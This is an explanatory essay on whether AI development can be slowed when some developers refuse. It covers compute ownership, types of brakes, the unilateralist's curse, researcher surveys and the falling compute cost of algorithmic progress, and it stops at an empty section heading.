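# Slowing AI when some developers will not stop

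## Who builds advanced AI and what slowing it would mean

Advanced artificial intelligence comes from frontier developers, the few organisations able to train the most capable models of the day. Most are American companies, and their very large general-purpose models include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of these companies have proposed slowing the work down, mostly so that safety research and government can catch up. A brake is any measure meant to delay AI abilities. The usual objection to a brake is that somebody will ignore it. A holdout is a person, company or state that goes on developing advanced AI while others hold back. How much a brake can achieve depends heavily on who the holdouts are and what resources they have.

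### What goes into a frontier model

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list three technical inputs to AI, plus the skilled people who combine them. Data is the text, images and code from which a model learns. Algorithms are the model's design and the procedure by which it learns. Compute is computing power, which specialists measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. This algorithmic progress is fast, though nobody knows exactly how fast. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year.

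Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. To train one, a developer chooses a design, gathers data, and uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to process the data and adjust the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until its outputs improve. After more tuning, the finished weights are stored as a file. Running the model means using those weights to process a request. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes a handful. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and change the model. The best of these open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of AI agents on research, still takes whole data centres.

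*The price of the frontier*, by the writer Poleg, charts estimates of training costs up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI. The most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. That covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs behind its released models. Much of the rest went on experiments, and a competitor who learns from the leader which ones worked can avoid a good part of that cost. In an older breakdown of development costs, Epoch AI put staff at 29–49%, hardware at 47–67% and energy at a few per cent.

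Total compute budgets, which also pay for running models for customers, are even larger. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Most of this money ends up in chips, and few companies own them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and Epoch AI notes that they get almost all of theirs from cloud providers. The usual unit of account is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Epoch AI's rough estimates for the end of 2025 look like this:

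| Who | AI chips, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| World (all chips sold) | about 20 million |
| Google | about 5 million, owned |
| Meta | about 2.3 million, owned |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million, nearly all rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more, nearly all rented |
| All Chinese companies together | a little over 1 million, owned |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 in use |

Google and Meta use many of their chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations, so their AI labs have less compute than these totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute.

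These numbers are why so many proposals for slowing AI start with hardware. Data, methods and finished models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips, however, are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, that big clusters of them use enough power to be noticed, and that very few firms control key steps in making them.

### Four kinds of holdout

A lone enthusiast with a home computer or a rented server may be able to run and modify an open-weight model, but has nowhere near enough computing power to train a frontier model from scratch. A server with eight H100s has about 1/200,000 of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. For now, any danger lone enthusiasts pose comes from using models that better-funded developers trained.

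Small companies and research groups, including most university laboratories, can rent chips on the open market and develop new ideas. A group with $10 million for compute would have a fiftieth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. Sastry and colleagues observe that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed no more data or compute than researchers already had. But its inventors worked at Google, so it is weak evidence of what a small team can do alone.

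Another group is large companies that decline to join a slowdown. They have the chips, staff and revenue to matter, and if one of them is close to the frontier, it can offset much of what the others achieve by slowing down. Voluntary schemes tend to leave some well-equipped firm outside. When the White House unveiled a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord deals with controls and audits and does not limit the pace of development, so Microsoft was not holding out against a slowdown, but its absence shows that one of the five biggest owners of AI chips can decline to sign a voluntary agreement.

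States are the hardest case because they can fund their own programmes, shelter companies that other countries would restrain, and keep inspectors away from their military data centres. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Most people in this debate have China in mind. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the compute in Epoch AI's count, less than any one of the top American owners, though the true share may be somewhat higher because smuggled chips can go unrecorded. The United States could also be a holdout, and would be far better equipped, because the five companies with 71% of the chips are all American.

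### Preventing, delaying and changing who is first

Preventing a technology means that nobody ever builds it, while delaying it means that the first builder gets there later. Changing who builds it first may not change the date. For example, a country that cannot buy chips falls behind, but the leader continues at the same pace. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the overall pace of progress from its distribution between countries, and say that control over chips can alter both.

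Slowing down can delay an AI ability even when it doesn't prevent it. Sceptics often overlook this when they argue that slowing down is pointless because somebody will always carry on. Suppose three developers would reach some ability in January 2028, January 2029 and January 2031. If the leader slows by six months, it still gets there first, but in July 2028. If the leader stops altogether, the runner-up gets there first, and the ability arrives a year late. If the top two both stop, the third developer gets there first, and the ability arrives three years late.

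In general, if developer *i* would reach the ability at date *t<sub>i</sub>*, the ability first exists at *T* = min(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>n</sub>*). Delaying it only requires the earliest date to move later, while preventing it requires every date to be put off forever, so it may still be possible to slow an ability that cannot be fully prevented. Slowing it can still be hard, because if two developers are level and one stops, *T* barely changes. The dates also depend on one another. Holdouts copy from leaders, so a leader's halt may set them back, but the staff and chips it frees may help a rival arrive sooner.

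In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph argues for slowing down. These positions don't contradict each other, but they are somewhat harder to reconcile given Barnett's point that a government needs largely the same monitoring to slow AI as to halt it.

How much a slowdown can achieve depends largely on why stopping is infeasible. If the only holdouts are small developers that nobody could find, a slowdown among the large developers still works, because the small ones are so far behind. A powerful rival that refuses inspection is a much bigger problem, because it can defeat a verified slowdown as easily as a verified halt. The possible delay then shrinks to roughly the time by which the leaders are ahead of the next developer. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays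 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

### The kinds of brake

The vocabulary is unsettled. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a forecasting group, counts a temporary pause as one way of pacing, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing does not mean halting training. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find the word vague, and would tie it to stated thresholds and to moving people and chips into safety work and practical uses of AI. The main kinds of brake are these:

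- A pause stops a stated kind of development for a time.
- A conditional pause begins only when tests find a dangerous ability; *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions, from purely voluntary to legally required.
- Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a licence requirement or a prohibition.
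- An allocation rule reserves part of a developer's compute for other purposes; the AI Futures Project suggests, for example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research.
- A waiting period is a set time after training, perhaps nine months, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones.
- A risk threshold lets a company continue only while outside assessors put the danger below a fixed ceiling.
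- Hardware controls, including export controls, restrict who can buy or use advanced chips.
- A ban forbids a kind of development with no end date, or until stated conditions hold.

Companies can adopt some of these alone, governments can impose them, and a treaty can commit several states to the same one.

### From the 2023 letter to late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did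 not sign, as The Indian Express recalls, and the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter neglected harms AI was already doing. No pause followed, and Musk's company xAI went on to build some of the largest data centres in the field. In 2025 the same institute published a statement, now with over 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly backs it. Attitudes inside the companies changed in 2026, as AI models did more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported in July that employees of rival laboratories had jointly asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not yet ask anyone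 to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, arguing that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but the American and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, did not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. By the end of November OpenAI had briefly paused one training run and Anthropic had put off its next by at least six weeks, while Amodei was asking for a law that would slow every American frontier developer.

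## Why some developers go on when most hold back

If many developers each choose whether to stop, at least one will probably go ahead, even if almost all of them are willing to stop. Suppose that *N* developers decide independently, and that each goes ahead with probability *p*. They all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 5% with 5 developers, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

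Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same papers, watch each other and often answer to the same government, so they are more likely to stop or carry on together than the formula implies. A law or a frightening accident could also lower *p* for everyone at once. But to keep the chance of a holdout among 500 developers below 5%, each would need about a 99.99% chance of holding back.

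### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that goes on when others hold back need not be greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them could take some step alone, and they disagree only about whether it is a good idea. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the group takes harmful steps too often. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Plenty of other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

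In the mathematical version, the step has a true value *V*\* that nobody knows. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error below *x*. When *V*\* is negative, each person wrongly decides to act with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and at least one of *N* people does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

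Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and people estimate that value with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person acts only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%, so one person working alone would usually get it right. The chance that at least one person acts rises to about 50% among four people, 58% among five and 97% among twenty.

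Nobody in this model is biased towards acting. The average of twenty estimates would probably be close to −1, and anyone who saw it would not take the step. But whether anyone takes the step depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item. Economists call this the winner's curse.

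The curse also applies in reverse. When any one member of a group can block a plan, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. An agreement to slow AI that required unanimous consent could therefore fail because one developer overestimated the value of continuing or one government underestimated the value of the agreement.

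### The principle of conformity and its critics

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People acting for the common good who know that others could take the same step should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias.

People can start by sharing evidence and debating it, but this often fails to produce agreement, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In the paper's worked example, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best rule for two people is for each to act only if their estimate is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold is 1.

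The last approach leaves people's beliefs alone and asks them to defer only in what they do. They might follow an existing law, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism. For five people with the same normally distributed errors, the chance that the step goes ahead works out as follows:

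| Rule | Harmful step (true value −1) | Beneficial step (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

Caution is cheap here. Voting cuts the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 3% and almost never blocks a good one.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. They admit it isn't clear that following the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, because a lot of progress came from people whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes that admission. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually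 Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, so adding a conscious rule would make them too timid. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse affects only people who ignore their own fallibility. This is right, but it is more a clarification than an objection, since a person who allowed for their own fallibility would adopt exactly the threshold of 0.54 or 1.

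Bostrom and colleagues reply to the historical objection that mavericks who succeeded are easier to remember than those who did damage. They add that scholars in earlier centuries were probably much too deferential, so a push towards acting alone did some good. Modern science rewards being first, so it has less need of that push. The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it is weaker where a mistake would be vast and permanent, the kind of mistake that people who want to slow AI fear.

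A bigger problem with using the principle to restrain AI developers is that it applies only to people who are acting for the common good and who accept that they might be the over-optimistic one. It does not cover a company that expects to make money or a government that wants a military advantage. Governments can replace the principle with law inside their own borders, but the paper notes that the country most optimistic about the technology is then the most likely to allow it.

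It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who think a project harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can is biased towards going ahead. Someone who thinks frontier AI too dangerous to build, for example, is unlikely to be running a company that builds it, and the millions of people it would affect don't have the data centres needed to build it.

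### What enthusiasts want

The people in the model differ only in the errors they make. Real enthusiasts also have motives, but there is rather little evidence about these motives, mostly candid remarks and surveys that few people answered.

Curiosity is one reason some developers go on. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists reasons that people worried about AI had for not trying to slow it. One was that creating new minds out of mathematics is "an incredibly deep and interesting intellectual project", and another was a dislike of siding with Luddites. People who don't fear the technology presumably feel this way even more strongly.

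Some developers hope that advanced AI will cure them. Grace describes people who believe it could bring very long and healthy lives. A delay would make little difference to later generations, but it could mean that people alive today die just before the cures arrive. According to a summary on the website Stellar Moments, the transhumanist Max More openly argues that everyone is dying of ageing, so if AI could solve that, blocking it would also cause deaths. Someone who believes this will think that slowing AI kills people, and won't be much swayed by hearing that everyone else has agreed to it.

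Profit is an obvious reason to go on, though companies seldom give it. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed that year's pause letter, notes that Microsoft's chief executive announced "a race starts today" as the company put ChatGPT into its search engine. Several signatories thought the software industry had encouraged developers for decades to put speed over caution. Status has a similar effect in universities, where careers depend on publishing first, though nobody seems to have measured how much this matters in AI.

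A more respectable motive is the belief that if they don't build the AI, somebody worse will. Grace cites the writer Scott Alexander's worry that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones would build it first. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saying that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem of making AI friendly, "so our mission: just go do it".

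The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned in much the same way about the atomic bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared a German bomb, and the conversations that followed led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. People who act because they fear a rival can overestimate that rival as easily as they can underestimate the technology's danger.

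Many developers in 2026 continue less out of enthusiasm than because they expect their rivals to continue. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of more than 1,100 signatories of the July statement on pacing AI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* reports that everyone in the industry told a BBC journalist that if their company paused, others would not. These people might stop if their rivals did, but committed enthusiasts would not, because an agreement among rivals gives them no reason to.

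### What researchers say about speed and risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so competition between projects can't explain their preferences. More respondents wanted faster progress (22.8% somewhat faster, 15.6% much faster) than slower progress (29.9% somewhat slower, 4.8% much slower), and the other 26.9% preferred the current speed.

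In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But 58%, including almost half of the optimists, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Many researchers evidently accept a risk of that size for the benefits they hope to gain, or think that slowing down wouldn't reduce it.

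Other surveys found less alarm. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. It found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, as their greatest worry. Misuse and misinformation came up far more often. However, a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else.

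Of the survey's respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, was inevitable, and those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. We can't tell from the survey which view came first. But someone who expects the technology to arrive regardless would plausibly see little point in holding back, and if enough people think this way, they help bring it about.

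Views of the risk also differ between groups of experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 43% of AI experts agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. When asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.

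Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers, and nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The two reports may describe the same poll, with the second figure also including researchers who wanted a halt. The sample was small and the question was different, so the poll can't establish that opinion has changed.

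Low response rates weaken all these surveys. The rate was about 15% for Grace and colleagues and under 8% for O'Donovan and colleagues. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. But a large field would stop by itself only if almost no one wanted to press on, and no plausible correction to these surveys would bring the share who do close to zero.

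### Is one holdout enough?

Whether it matters that some developers go on depends on what a single holdout can do. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing danger by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone and fail if one person defects. Others need a majority, such as most voters or most countries. Others, which he called local, need only a few people with enough talent and money. He thought speeding up a good technology was a local task, slowing a dangerous one took a majority and was difficult, and halting one altogether tended to require everyone's cooperation, which was impossible to get.

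So even this pessimistic scheme leaves room for slowing down, but a majority strategy works only if a lone defector can't cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this depended on the technology and was entirely outside human control. He feared that a lone defector could cause a catastrophe with AI, and that if people kept developing it, someone eventually would.

The card comparison leaves out how many people are able to go ahead and how quickly they can do so. Grace complains that arguments about AI often treat any force above zero as unlimited, so that a rule counts as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project. Whether one holdout is enough depends largely on what that developer is trying to do.

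It takes only one person or group to make a dangerous result public. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and printed it, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. Nobody can take back a published idea, and AI has a great many possible publishers. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 authors of AI-related papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. If they all knew a dangerous method and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it, about 17 of them would be expected to do so. A strong majority of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* thought that institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. Such reviews would catch honest misjudgements but would not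 stop an author who skips them.

Readers of *The Progressive* did not, however, acquire hydrogen bombs, because they had no plutonium and no weapons factory. Training a frontier model likewise takes scarce hardware as well as the will and the knowledge. If only a fraction *q* of developers have the hardware, the chance that at least one is both willing and able is 1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 500 developers, each with a 1% chance of being willing, that chance is 99% if all of them have the hardware and 5% if only one in a hundred does.

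That figure is too optimistic because willingness to continue and access to hardware are related. The organisations that own or rent huge clusters got them because they wanted to build advanced AI. If there are only five and each has a 50% chance of carrying on, the chance of at least one holdout is 97%. Scarce hardware makes the possible holdouts few, easy to find and dependent on others, even though it doesn't make everybody stop. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, would need their cloud providers' cooperation to defy a slowdown.

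It also limits what a holdout can achieve alone. A published method is available in full the day it appears, but a developer that keeps training can get only as far as its own chips and staff allow. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers estimated that AI progress over the previous decade would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. Opinions varied widely, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question, but the answers fit the view that a few determined people without hardware would fall well behind. How far behind depends on how much compute a dangerous ability requires.

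## What individuals and small groups can do with little hardware

Inventing a better way to train AI can take very little hardware, but using the invention to build a frontier model takes a great deal. A lone researcher can therefore help advance AI, though far from able to build a dangerous system alone. That may change as algorithmic progress continues, though researchers disagree widely about how soon.

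### What it takes to invent a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements in pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. All 36 went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open-weight models when released, and their developers described the training in detail.

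For each improvement, Barnett went back to the original research paper and added up the operations behind every model the researchers had trained for it, including those they trained only to see what happened when they left a component out. Barnett also estimated how many operations per second their chips could perform, since some methods need many chips at once but only briefly. Counting an H100 as 1,000 trillion operations per second, some of the results look like this:

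| Improvement | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | under 0.1 |
| PTD-P, a way of splitting training across many chips | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's main calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 10<sup>23</sup> | unknown |
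| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | unknown |

Nine of the 36 improvements used almost no operations. Eight of them are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But most still needed a lot of hardware, and nobody with a single server could have tested PTD-P properly.

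Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the improvements if each project had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. That half consists of the nine that used almost no compute and around ten others. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, although Barnett could estimate the hardware for only 23 of the 36. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of a cap, because researchers under one would waste less and run their chips for longer. Barnett concluded that caps on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

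These figures understate what a lone researcher would need. They cover only published successes, not the failed experiments that came before. They also cover only the first demonstration of a method, but proving that it works in a large model may take far more compute. Barnett also had to leave out secret methods and everything that happens after pre-training.

The experiments are also becoming more expensive. Among improvements that used a significant amount of compute, the operations required grew 2.53-fold a year and the hardware 2.14-fold, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical improvement about doubled each year. Most of the improvements that needed little compute are old. Of the eight improvements from 2024 in the catalogue, seven took more than 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the trends continue, the median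 improvement in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

A small group with some money could still do some of this research. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of their rated speed perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If operations were the only constraint, that would be enough to repeat the published experiments for any one of the 36 improvements except multi-token prediction. But a group with enough hardware to repeat the experiments may not be able to invent such an improvement, and companies produced 29 of the 36.

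### Why large developers gain most

Barnett's count gives every improvement equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the sources of that gain.

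They trained small models with and without various newer components and measured how many times more compute the older versions needed to perform equally well. This ratio is the gain, and it can vary with the amount of compute used. Together, the components they tested gave a gain of less than a factor of 10. Published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

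They propose that the gain from better algorithms, *f*(*C*), grows with training compute, *C*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for large training runs in 2023, gives a gain of 352 times. At that scale, the Chinchilla rule contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given a gain of only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware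 over the same period.

Barnett's catalogue includes both of the big changes, the transformer and Chinchilla. The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips, and 16 H100s could repeat them in about two hours. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations. An individual could therefore have afforded to discover the transformer, one of the most valuable ideas in modern AI, but would have gained little from it because most of its value appeared only in much larger models.

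They might not even have recognised the idea, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an idea of this kind can look unimpressive in a small test, or worse than the method it would replace. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) saw this in experiments on small models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Methods they expected to help mainly at large scale made the small models worse, while methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5.

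The weak point is the extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, but the conclusions concern training runs about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on better data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

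*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. Barnett similarly thinks that scarce compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. If so, a long halt to large training runs might make small-scale methods improve faster than they have in the past.

Evidence from released models also suggests that small developers can match older frontier models but not current ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. But the compute needed to reach a fixed and rather low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and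 reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when the analysis included small developers, perhaps partly because small models can learn from the outputs of larger ones.

Training even a famously efficient model is far beyond what a small group can do with little hardware. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 31 million for a comparable Llama model. Sixteen chips of the kind DeepSeek used would take 20 years to train DeepSeek-V3.

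### How fast the compute requirement falls

The highest of the common estimates comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several levels of ability and measured how quickly that minimum fell. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined 38 tests into one scale of ability and separated the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments that paired published model designs from different years with public training data from different years.

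| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 16-fold (median) or about 60-fold (weighted average) | Matching an ability that an earlier model had reached, 2023–2025 |
| Anson Ho | 10-fold, probably between 2 and 50 | A best guess for all kinds of training |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold, with estimates from 1 to 50 | The most capable models |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
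| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Gains they could explain in large models, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 1.3-fold | Very small models, 2012–2023 |

Much of the disagreement comes from these people measuring different things. Scher distinguishes catching up with an existing ability from advancing the frontier. Catching up can be faster because followers know the ability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The higher figures are therefore more relevant to a small group trying to reproduce what a large company has already done, at least while the group can use the leader's models and methods.

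Scher's figures are uncertain, though. The yearly fall ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level of ability. A commenter blamed the result on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but when Scher removed them the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, but still argued that Scher's method overstates the rate because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

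Ho, Denain and colleagues needed to know how much extra compute improves a model when the algorithms stay the same, but they had suitable data for only three families of Llama models. Their central estimate of yearly progress was four- or fivefold with two of the families and 20-fold with the third, and the margins of error ran from no progress to 50-fold.

The estimates also differ in how much of training they include. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, but much recent progress has come from later stages, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Anson Ho's tenfold figure is meant to account for those stages, but it is a guess because companies publish so little about them.

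*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress came from better training data. Patel and Han's experiments support this for small models. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. This helps small groups, because anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. Their experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so they would have missed most gains that depend on scale.

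### When a fixed ability comes within reach

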